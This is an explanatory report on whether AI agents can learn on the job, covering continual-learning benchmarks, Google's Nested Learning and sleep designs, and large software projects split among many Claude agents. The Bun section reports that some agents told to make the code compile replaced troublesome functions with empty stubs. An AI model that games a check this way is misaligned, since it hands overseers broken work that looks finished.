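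An agent can also go wrong by trusting a saved record that was once accurate but is now out of date. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 161 service tasks, such as bookings and orders, that continue over several sessions. Five models attempted each task three times. They succeeded at least once on 68% to 78% of tasks, but all three times on only 33% to 48%. Most failures involved skipped steps, usually lookups such as checking a customer's membership status. The researchers think the agents treated information from old sessions as current, which they infer from the lookups the agents skipped. The benchmark counts a skipped lookup as a failure even if the final booking is right, so some of these failures would have done no harm, but a booking that uses an expired membership would.

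### The Continual Learning Exam

The most demanding of these tests is the *Continual Learning Exam*, for which more than 50 professionals wrote 120 jobs from 89 occupations. Each job has five levels, which are separate assignments in the same role. In one job, a chip engineer compares an old processor design with its latest version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares it for a security review and writes a list of known faults for customers. The agent works with real files and simulated versions of email, Slack and other programs, and changes made at one level carry over to the next.

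Every model's weights stayed fixed. Only the notes and procedures in the harness could change, and these carried over from job to job through all 120. The exam therefore tests Nathan Lambert's suggestion that better workarounds might make a special solution to continual learning unnecessary.

A separate agent marks each submission against a checklist, and the submission must pass every item. An agent that fails a level can't attempt the later ones, which also count as failed. The researchers ran the whole exam in two settings. In the first, the agent had one submission per level. In the second, an agent whose first submission failed learned which broad category of the checklist it had failed and could submit once more.

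The headline figures come from the second setting, which allowed a second submission per level. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 jobs (23.3%). With one submission per level, it passed 42.2% of levels and completed 20.0% of jobs. The second setting raised the cost of the run from $411 to $721. Across all 17 combinations of model and harness, the median system completed only 8.3% of jobs, even with the second submission.

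The marking adds some uncertainty to the scores. The marking agent agreed with human markers on 96.9% of individual checklist items, but that doesn't establish how often it gets a whole level right. An average level has 27 items, so if disagreements were independent, the agent would match the humans on every item only about 42% of the time. The scores are likely to be more accurate than this suggests, because disagreements probably cluster and many would fall on submissions that fail anyway.

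One simple assumption comes close to both headline figures. The following is back-of-envelope arithmetic and not a result from the exam. Suppose an agent has a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reaches. It would complete all five levels with probability 0.75⁵, or 23.7%. The share of levels it passed would be

(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) / 5 = 45.8%

The actual pass rates varied more. Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the later levels it reached.

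An agent could produce this pattern without learning anything if the levels were equally hard, or while learning a lot if they got harder, which they probably do. The average checklist grows from 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. If the chance of getting each item right stayed the same, an agent with a 75% chance of getting every item right at level one would have only a 57% chance at level five. To stay at 75%, it would have to halve its errors per item.

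The scores are also biased in the other direction, because only jobs that the agent has handled well so far reach level five. Its pass rate there may be high because those jobs suit it. The scores don't show how much of the result comes from learning, difficulty or this selection of easier jobs.

The difference between the two settings doesn't measure learning, because it combines the effect of feedback with the benefit of another attempt. Comparing harnesses doesn't measure it either. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw, with two submissions each. The harnesses may keep different notes, but they also differ in how they run tools and manage the context window.

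### What a better test would need

The most useful addition to the exam would be a run of the same agent with its memory switched off, as in MERIT. The exam's designers describe such a comparison, in which they would reset the harness before each job and keep the model, tasks, feedback and budgets the same. They haven't published results from one. If the agent did better with its notes than without, lessons from earlier jobs must have helped.

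That comparison wouldn't show whether experience within a job helps, because the agent would still carry its notes from level one to level five. Testers could measure this by starting a fresh agent at level four, with the correct files from the first three levels but no notes, and comparing its pass rate with that of an agent that had worked through the earlier levels of the same jobs. The exam's software already allows an agent to start partway through a job. The fresh agent's scores would also show how hard each level is.

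A second submission without feedback would separate the value of the hint from the value of another try. Repeated runs would also matter, because the models in MOMENTO often succeeded once and failed the next time. Changing the order of the jobs would matter too, because the exam uses one fixed sequence and a lesson from the tenth job can only help with later ones.

Forecasters would also need to compare successive models with and without memory. Google's Gemini Flash versions 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 passed 21.0%, 25.3% and 21.2% of the exam's levels, with one submission each and all in the same harness. Without runs that have memory switched off, nobody can tell whether the models got better at using their notes while getting worse at something else.

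## Google's attempts to let a trained model keep learning

The best agent in the Continual Learning Exam kept adding to its notes while its weights stayed frozen, and it passed fewer than half of the levels. Some researchers think agents will stay limited until experience can change their weights as well. Google Research has published two designs for this, Nested Learning in November 2025 and the sleep framework, which it announced on 27 October 2026.

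### The dispute over frozen weights

A new employee may take six months or more to become worth their salary, because much of a job consists of things nobody has written down. A language model with frozen weights starts every session with the knowledge it had when training ended. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Dwarkesh Patel on Patel's podcast in late 2025 that this is a major obstacle to general intelligence. In August 2025, Dario Amodei said there was "some evidence" the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas made a stronger claim, forecasting a solution in 2026.

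Patel gives a good account of the case against his own view in a later essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Models need vastly more examples than people do, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A model's ability to learn from the text in its context window then matters most, and that has been improving. If windows keep growing, a company could paste in a record of the first six months of the job. For a worker who reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day, six months comes to about 3.75 million tokens, roughly twice the largest windows on offer. Patel notes that video fills a window much faster than text.

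He replies that training in advance works best when thousands of copies can practise the same task in a simulator. Coding suits this, but online shopping doesn't, because Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Patel thinks this partly explains why AI has been slow to master ordinary computer use, even though success is easy to check. If he is right, a system may have to learn many jobs by doing them.

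The problem was still open in September 2026, when Patel (2026) asked three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* what might prevent superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the model developer Zyphra pointed to a combination of poor generalisation and failure to solve continual learning, although he thought this outcome unlikely. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, agreed.

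### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

Every weight in a neural network contributes to many answers, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil others.

A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows the effect. For inputs x and y, it outputs ax + by. Suppose training has set both weights to 1 so that the inputs (1, 1) correctly give 2. An engineer then trains the network on a new example, in which the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is 0, b doesn't affect the output, so training changes only a, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for the old one.

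The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would get both answers right. Training on the new example alone won't find them, because it doesn't measure the error on the old one. Researchers first saw this kind of forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models may suffer more from it. Developers can avoid the problem by retraining on all the old and new data, but that is slow and expensive.

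### Three classic remedies

IBM sorts the usual remedies into replay, regularisation and extra capacity. Replay mixes old examples, or examples the model regenerates, into the new training. If the engineer trains the toy network on both pairs of inputs, it can reach a = 3 and b = −1. Replay takes more computation as the amount of old knowledge to protect grows.

Regularisation limits how far important weights can move. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017. Training minimises

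L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new(θ) is the error on the new material. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after the old training, so the squared term grows as the weight moves away from its old value. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the old answers depend on that weight. Σᵢ adds up the penalties for all the weights, and the developer uses λ to set how much old knowledge counts relative to new. A weight with a low Fᵢ can change almost freely, while one with a high Fᵢ is pulled strongly back toward its old value.

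Both weights in the toy network mattered equally to the old answer, so F is 1 for each. If the error is half the squared difference, a stops at 2 when λ = 1. The network then gives 2 instead of 3 for the new inputs and 3 instead of 2 for the old ones. When λ = 9, a stops at 1.2, so the network nearly preserves the old answer but barely learns the new one. The method misses the perfect solution because it penalises each weight separately and ignores that a change in b could cancel a change in a.

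Adding capacity leaves the old weights unchanged. The engineer could give the toy network a third weight of 2 that acts only on the new kind of input, and both answers would be right. The network must then recognise which kind of input it has, and it grows with every addition. Developers often use a version called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which puts small trainable layers on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares these layers to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a few recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

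### Nested Learning and Hope

According to *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), today's language models have memory at only two speeds. Attention, which relates each word to earlier text, responds to every token but keeps nothing after the session ends. The weights that store what the model learned in training stay fixed afterward. The researchers compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

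Their design adds speeds in between by replacing each fixed block with a chain of blocks, all of which process the input. As text arrives, the system calculates how each block should change to reduce its errors and adds up these corrections. Each block applies its total only when its own interval ends. With intervals of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the fast block changes ten times over 10,000 steps, the middle block twice and the slow block once. The fast block adapts and forgets quickly, but the slow block changes little and keeps more, so the model can sometimes recover what the fast block has lost.

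Hope, the researchers' test model, combines this chain with a module from Titans, an earlier Google design that stores information according to how surprising it is. Hope can also learn to change its own update rule.

The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* reports tests on models with 340 million to 1.3 billion weights. At the largest size, after training on 100 billion tokens, Hope scored about 58 on the benchmarks, compared with about 57 for Titans and 52 for a standard Transformer, the usual design for language models, so Titans already had most of Hope's lead over the Transformer. These scores measure what a model gained from ordinary training, so they don't show whether it keeps learning afterwards. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results didn't resolve forgetting, although they suggested that spreading updates over several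 timescales could reduce it.

### How the sleep framework works

Nested Learning's inventors acknowledge that the model can still forget when all the blocks update at the same moment, as they would at step 10,000 in the example above. The chain also has a fixed capacity, so new knowledge can displace old.

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) address both problems by adding a phase in which the model takes no new input. The first version of the paper appeared in September 2025, more than a year before Google Research's announcement in *The sleep framework*.

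The first stage, consolidation, runs just before a fast block updates and loses what it holds:

1. The software calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It switches on a small group of unused weights, called an expert, in the next slower block.
3. It compares two versions of the model. The "teacher" is the model before the update. The "student" has the updated fast block and the new expert.
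4. It trains only the new expert, until the student's output resembles the teacher's. The student also earns a reward for continuing the teacher's texts with the same meaning and similar wording.
5. It applies the update, clears the temporary experts from the fast block and keeps the new one in the slower block.

This combines extra capacity with a form of replay, since the model generates its own practice text. But the capacity is limited, because engineers build the spare weights into the model at the start and leave them switched off until needed. The slowest block has no slower one to pass its experts to, so a model that ran for long enough would presumably run out of spare weights.

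In the second stage, dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. As the model writes, the software brings in randomly chosen experts to mix in unrelated knowledge. It keeps the most promising pieces and a few random ones, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the pieces that improve the copy's performance. OpenAI also uses the word "dreaming" for the process that rewrites ChatGPT's notes, but Google's dreaming changes the model's weights.

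Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that, according to Google's own post, the model's architecture is fixed and people set the training rules. Some viral posts claimed instead that the model makes itself smarter.

### What the sleep tests found

The table compares the sleep method with the model before extra training and with the best rival method in each test. Scores are percentages, and the mathematics results come from a model with 8 billion weights.

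| Test | No extra training | Best rival | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from a single passage | 31.9 | 46.7 | 48.9 |
| Facts from 200 passages | 31.9 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| Abstract puzzles | 0 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| AIME mathematics, 2024 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| AIME mathematics, 2025 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 69.0 |
| HMMT mathematics, 2025 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 46.1 |

In the tests on facts, the model studied passages and then answered questions without seeing them again. Most of the gain came from dreaming, since the score for a single passage fell to 35.7% without it. The sleep method scored only two or three points higher than the best rival, SEAL, which also has a model write its own training material. Even the best version got more than half of the questions wrong. Behrouz and colleagues don't compare these scores with those of a model that has the passage in its context window, as it would with a retrieval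 system.

The puzzle result comes from a model with a billion weights that made five attempts at each of eight puzzles, so the sleep method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and SEAL in 29. The team had removed puzzles that were unsolvable under standard settings. An AIME set has 30 problems, so the AIME gains amount to about one and a half extra problems for 2024 and a quarter of a problem for 2025.

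The best evidence on forgetting comes from a translation test in which models learned Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from their earlier training, one after the other. Hope with three consolidation stages did almost as well after learning both languages as it did after learning each one alone. A model that learned only through its context window lost most of its gains, and ordinary further training made the model forget at least one of the languages. Hope with consolidation also beat elastic weight consolidation at sorting text into categories that arrive over time, in tests using models of 3 and 8 billion weights. These results are encouraging, but the translation test covered only two languages.

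Hope also found facts in texts of up to 10 million tokens, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000. The comparison favors Hope because the researchers trained the small models, including Hope, for this benchmark but not the OpenAI models. Without that training, Hope's score dropped substantially.

The largest model the team trained for these results had 8 billion weights, which is below frontier size, and GPT-4 appears only as a comparison. Leading companies rarely disclose the size of their models, but some openly published ones have hundreds of billions of weights. The sleep method needs about four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of training steps. It still reached a given mathematics score in less time, but that may not hold for a model a hundred times larger or after a thousand sleeps.

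### Whether outside notes count as memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit verdict that today's models lack this ability. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people to score ten abilities, each worth 10 points. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 27, but both got 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering the gist of a story, repeating a sequence after a delay, and continuing to follow a user's corrections without a reminder.

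Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities because a system can solve a general task through "compensatory strategies". By that reasoning, a long context window or a searchable database doesn't count as long-term memory, because it lets the model work around a missing ability, much as a diary helps a person with amnesia.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the total is still too generous, because strengths elsewhere make up for the zero. He uses a range of averages that penalise weak abilities more and more heavily, and GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24% across that range. (His figure for the simple average is a point higher than the original.) If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30% and nothing else changed, the simple average would rise by only 3 points, to 60%, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth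 root, would rise from zero to about 54%.

People who want work done may not care where a system keeps its memories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that even models without continual learning could have "a transformational impact", as Transformer reports. Anthropic, where Amodei and Douglas work, has since published research on improving notes stored outside the model. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes the experiments, in which Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red. Anthropic released them on 6 November.

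The older Sonnet 3.7 filled 413 files with almost a million characters in about 10,000 steps and won one of the game's badges. Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 43,000 characters in ten files and won four. Fable 5 is much newer, so its better notes can't explain the whole difference. In another run, a model wrongly recorded that a building stood on the far side of a mountain. It fell from the same ledge three times and turned back. Anthropic then had the model check its notes against the session log, a process the company also calls dreaming. The model corrected the error and got past the mountain in just under 2,000 steps.

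This is a company's demonstration in a single game, but it shows that a system can learn from a mistake without changing its weights. Notes work well for facts that fit in a sentence, such as where a building stands. They are probably worse for skills that are hard to put into words, where changing the weights would help most.

### Obstacles to using this in a product

A company would have to decide whose conversations change which weights. If every user's conversations changed one shared model, it might reveal one person's private remarks to another. Giving each user separate weights avoids this. These could be stored in a small LoRA layer, which takes about as much memory as a short iPhone video, according to Transformer. At 100 megabytes each, layers for 100 million users would fill 10 petabytes, which a large company could afford. But a server that now answers many people with the same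 weights would have to load different ones for each person.

Testing would also become harder. A developer can test a frozen model before release and sell it for months, but if the weights changed every night, the tested model would soon no longer be the one in use. Goodhart told IBM that trust in AI rests on the expectation that "If it worked yesterday, it should work today", and that a model which behaves differently for different users raises security problems. The developer could repeat its tests after every update and undo the bad ones, but with separate weights for each user it would have to do this millions of times. Outsiders might not know that anything had changed, since such updates would have no release date, as Search Engine Journal notes.

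Deleting what a model has learned may be the hardest obstacle. A ChatGPT user can find and erase a stored note, even if copies remain elsewhere. A fact in the weights can't be erased this way, because many numbers encode it together and also encode other things. Google's design might help a little, since each consolidation writes to its own expert, which an engineer could remove. But this would also remove everything else the model had learned in the same sleep, and it might not be enough, because dreaming deliberately mixes knowledge from different experts before training on it.

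### GPT-6 Astra as an editor of weights

GPT-6 Astra can edit another model's weights, as reports from early November 2026 said, but the edit repaired a fault and taught the model nothing new. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the work, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, on 2 November, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* (2026). They gave Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights that tended to repeat its reasoning until it ran out of space. Astra could run programs and test its ideas on practice problems.

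*«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Astra traced the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. On MATH-500, a set of 500 hard problems, the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The score on school mathematics rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

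Astra had enabled Qwen to use an ability it already had. When the researchers tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in this way, its mathematics didn't improve significantly, because its mistakes had no single cause that a small edit could fix. The team has published its logs, so others can check the work. The experiment didn't attempt continual learning, which would require adding knowledge repeatedly without damaging what the model already knew.

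### Douglas's forecast so far

By early November 2026, with about seven weeks of the year left, Douglas's forecast had not come true. He predicted a "satisfying" solution, which could reasonably mean a leading model that learns from use for months, keeps its old skills and outperforms the same model using only notes. Nobody has published such a result. Google's researchers still described deployed models as "largely static" in their 27 October post.

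The forecast looks better if a promising research method is enough to fulfill it. Hope's translation results suggest that a model can learn at least two things in turn with little forgetting, and Hope is far smaller than the systems Douglas works on. Companies may also have stronger unreleased results. It is too early to judge Patel's June 2025 forecast that a solution would take more than a few years.

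## Large software projects divided among many agents

Developers can give AI models larger projects even before the models can learn on the job. They can divide a project into pieces that a model with frozen weights can manage and run many copies at once, as Amodei imagined. Two Anthropic employees tried this on large software projects in 2026, and each had a working result within about two weeks.

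### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a programming language in which programmers release memory by hand. Forgetting to do so wastes memory, and doing it twice can crash the program. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically, and its compiler (the program that turns source code into a form the computer can run) rejects many of these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought rewriting it in Rust would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they couldn't improve anything else.

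*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes completing the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

Sumner wanted a literal translation that kept Bun's structure, so that his team would recognise the result. He and Claude spent about three hours working out how common Zig patterns should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide for the other agents. A second document listed when the program should release each piece of memory. Sumner tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting the rest.

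He used about 50 workflows, which are scripts that hand out tasks in a loop until none are left. Successive workflows translated the files, cleared the compiler's errors, got individual commands running and worked through the failing tests. For each task, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changed lines but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found that code which had compiled without errors asked a system library to close a data channel, then immediately released memory the library was still using.

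At the peak, 64 agents were working at once. They began in a single copy of the code, and about two minutes into the full translation they were undoing each other's work. One agent set aside all the unsaved changes, another brought them back, and then an agent threw them away. Sumner banned slow commands such as compiling, and every version-control command except those that save one named file. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so he made four copies and put 16 agents on each. When the compiler later reported about 16,000 errors, the workflow saved them to files and divided them among the agents, so no agent had to compile while others were editing.

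When told to make the code compile, some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Sumner checked the result with Bun's own tests, which are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, and so run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests make almost 1.4 million separate checks. He merged the new code only when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, without skipping or deleting any. The work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside customers.

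The tests didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's "assert" check always runs the code inside it, but the Rust check that replaced it is removed from the released version of a program, along with its contents. One such check contained the instruction to add a file to a list, so the released Bun stopped adding it, and a feature that refreshes web pages as developers edit them sometimes failed. In another case, an agent left a placeholder number in the code that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

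Anthropic has built its Claude Code tool on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. The software developer Simon Willison found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet public in his own copy of the tool (Willison, 2026). Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed the change, and he counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Building the same test project 2,000 times in a row now takes 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 before.

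### Writing a C compiler from nothing

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the C language that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They had no old program to translate. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access, although Claude's training data very probably included the code of other compilers.

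No agent was in charge. Each had its own copy of the code and usually picked the problem that seemed most obvious to tackle next. To claim a problem, it wrote a small text file naming it. If two agents claimed the same one, the version-control system rejected the second claim and that agent chose another problem. When an agent finished, it merged in everyone else's changes, uploaded its own and deleted the claim. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts. Carlini's script then started a new session with an empty context window, and the new agent caught up by reading notes left in the project.

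The 16 agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, so the average session lasted less than three hours even if all the agents ran day and night. The project is therefore weak evidence about time horizons.

Existing collections of compiler tests made the early work easy to divide, because each agent could take a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to compile it.

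The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. Compiling it is a single huge task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them working again with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler he could trust, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault involved at least one of the selected files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. Halving the group each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten attempts. Each agent could now look for different bugs in different files. Some files failed only in combination with another, so the agents had to search for such pairs afterwards.

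The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of code. It can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as SQLite, the Redis database and the game Doom. It still has to use GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which carry out the last steps of producing a program, were still faulty. It can't compile every project, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off.

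Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code and was nonetheless generally impressed.

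### Why these jobs could be divided

Both projects had a clear standard of correctness that tests could check automatically. The translated Bun should do what the old Bun did, and a compiled program should run properly. An agent could find out within minutes whether a change had helped, without asking a person or another agent. Errors usually accumulate over long jobs, but here the tests exposed many of them before other work depended on them.

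Most of the work also came in separate pieces. Bun had 1,448 files, and the compiler tests were independent of one another. But whether a job can be divided can depend on how it is tested. Agents could not divide the work on the kernel until Carlini found a way to test a few files at a time.

Neither bill includes the cost of the tests. Bun's team had built up its tests over several years, and Carlini says that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. A firm whose software has few tests would have to write them first, and someone would have to decide what the software should do. Many jobs can't be checked by tests at all. For example, if 16 agents each proposed a new feature for Bun, no test could show which was best.

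### One agent against several

Neither project shows what a single agent would have achieved. The best evidence on this comes from controlled experiments by researchers at Google and MIT, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They gave single agents and teams the same tasks, tools and instructions, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also tried to give a team no more computing than a single agent, so each member of a team could do less.

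The researchers tested four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked without contact, and a final step simply joined their answers. In the second, a coordinating agent divided the work and checked the results. In the third, agents debated as equals without a coordinator. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct contact between the agents. The table gives the share of tasks completed by a single agent and by two of the four kinds of team. Some of the figures for teams without contact are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

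| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |

Financial analysis gained the most because it splits easily into separate tasks. One agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent did these tasks in turn and explored each less thoroughly.

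The Minecraft tasks have steps that depend on each other. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall in three turns. A coordinated team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent had anything useful to do, and the messages used up computing that the team needed for the task. On these tasks, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

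Teams whose agents had no contact with each other did badly in most fields. Kim and colleagues estimate from the agents' logs that errors multiplied 17-fold in these teams and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator, measured by the extra computing the errors caused. The effect on results was much smaller. Averaged over the six fields in the table, teams without contact failed 62% of tasks, compared with about 55% for a single agent.

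A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, compared with 11.4 for a team whose members had no contact, 27.7 for a team with a coordinator and 44.3 for the combined kind. The paper calls this increase an overhead of 58% to 515%. One passage describes the overhead as extra tokens, but that is hard to reconcile with the matched budgets described elsewhere, so it is safer to read the figures as extra turns. By the paper's measure of successes per thousand tokens, a single agent was about three times as efficient as a team with a coordinator and five times as efficient as the combined kind.

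Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. If this holds, better models will need teams less often for jobs of a given size. But the rule is loose. On the office tasks, one agent already completed 63%, and a team of agents debating as equals reached 66%. The statistical evidence for the rule also weakened when the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

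These results don't contradict Sumner's or Carlini's experience, because the experiments compared a team and a single agent on the same amount of computing and did not score speed. Sumner and Carlini were willing to pay for more computing to finish sooner. The bug-fixing tasks were also much smaller than a whole compiler, and each combination of model and team was tested on only 20 of them. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now a generation or more old.

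Larger teams spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from their averages that a team of ten would need about 157 turns, 22 times as many as one agent. Sumner could run 64 agents because they mostly exchanged code, errors and review comments through files and didn't hold discussions.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), whose title refers to Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers can delay a project, reports a similar pattern for teams that build web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight and then rose again. Lower use per agent doesn't necessarily mean lower total use. If four agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight use 80,000 each, the total rises from 400,000 to 640,000. In these experiments, total use kept rising as teams grew past the most efficient size.

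### One agent with several unrelated jobs

None of this tests the other kind of multitasking, in which one agent switches between jobs. Carlini writes that a Claude Code session "can only do one thing at a time", but this is his judgement as a user, not a measurement. He avoided the problem by starting a new session for each task. Kim and colleagues also gave each agent or team a single task at a time.

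The evidence on switching is therefore indirect. Carlini limited his tests' output to a few lines because useless text crowds the context window. One of the MemoryArena agents made better choices with a short summary than with the full history. An agent that switched between a tax return, a website and a holiday booking would have irrelevant text from two jobs in its context while it worked on the third.

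Saving notes on each job and reloading them at every switch would avoid this. With 2,000 tokens of notes per job, 50 switches would mean rereading only 100,000 tokens. But the notes may leave out something the agent needs. Researchers could measure how much this hurts performance by giving an agent three jobs one after another, then the same jobs interleaved, and comparing the results. An always-on agent that tracks several projects for one user must be able to switch between them without losing track, and high scores on single tasks are weak evidence that it can.

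### The limit on the speed-up

Even a perfect team of agents can't finish a project in less time than its indivisible part takes. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours, of which 80 can be divided. With 16 agents, the divisible part takes 5 hours and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 25 hours, a fourfold speedup. With 64 agents, it takes 21.25 hours. Adding more agents can't bring it below 20 hours, so the speedup can't exceed fivefold.

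Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If p is the share of the work that can be divided and n is the number of agents, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

As n grows, p/n shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). Raising p therefore matters more than adding agents. If 95 of the 100 hours could be divided, 16 agents would finish in about 11 hours, and the speed-up could not exceed twentyfold with any number of agents.

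The formula leaves out coordination time. Suppose each agent adds half an hour of merging and checking that can't be done in parallel. The 100-hour project then takes 20 + 80/n + n/2 hours. The fastest team has 13 agents and takes almost 33 hours, which is only about three times as fast as one agent. A team of 64 would take 53 hours. Carlini's claim files and Sumner's restrictions on version control were ways to limit this extra work.

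### Where the undivided part lies

Translating the code took only a small part of the time in the Bun port. Sumner's record of saved changes shows that the agents had added about 758,000 lines by 4 p.m. on 4 May, nine hours after the first change, though none of it worked yet. The last tests passed early on 14 May, so even instant translation would have shortened those ten days by only about 4%. The agents also shared much of the later work, but some problems delayed them all. The machine crashed several times, and a single slow search could freeze its disk for minutes. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing the workflows when something went wrong.

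In an ordinary company, much of the undivided work is reviewing code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind MemoryArena) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before adoption. It provided AI coding tools without spending limits. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

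The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using the tools, adjusted for changes that affected everyone, and estimated a rise of about 46%. The gain was mostly in newer code. In code from before 2022, it was about 12% and could have been chance.

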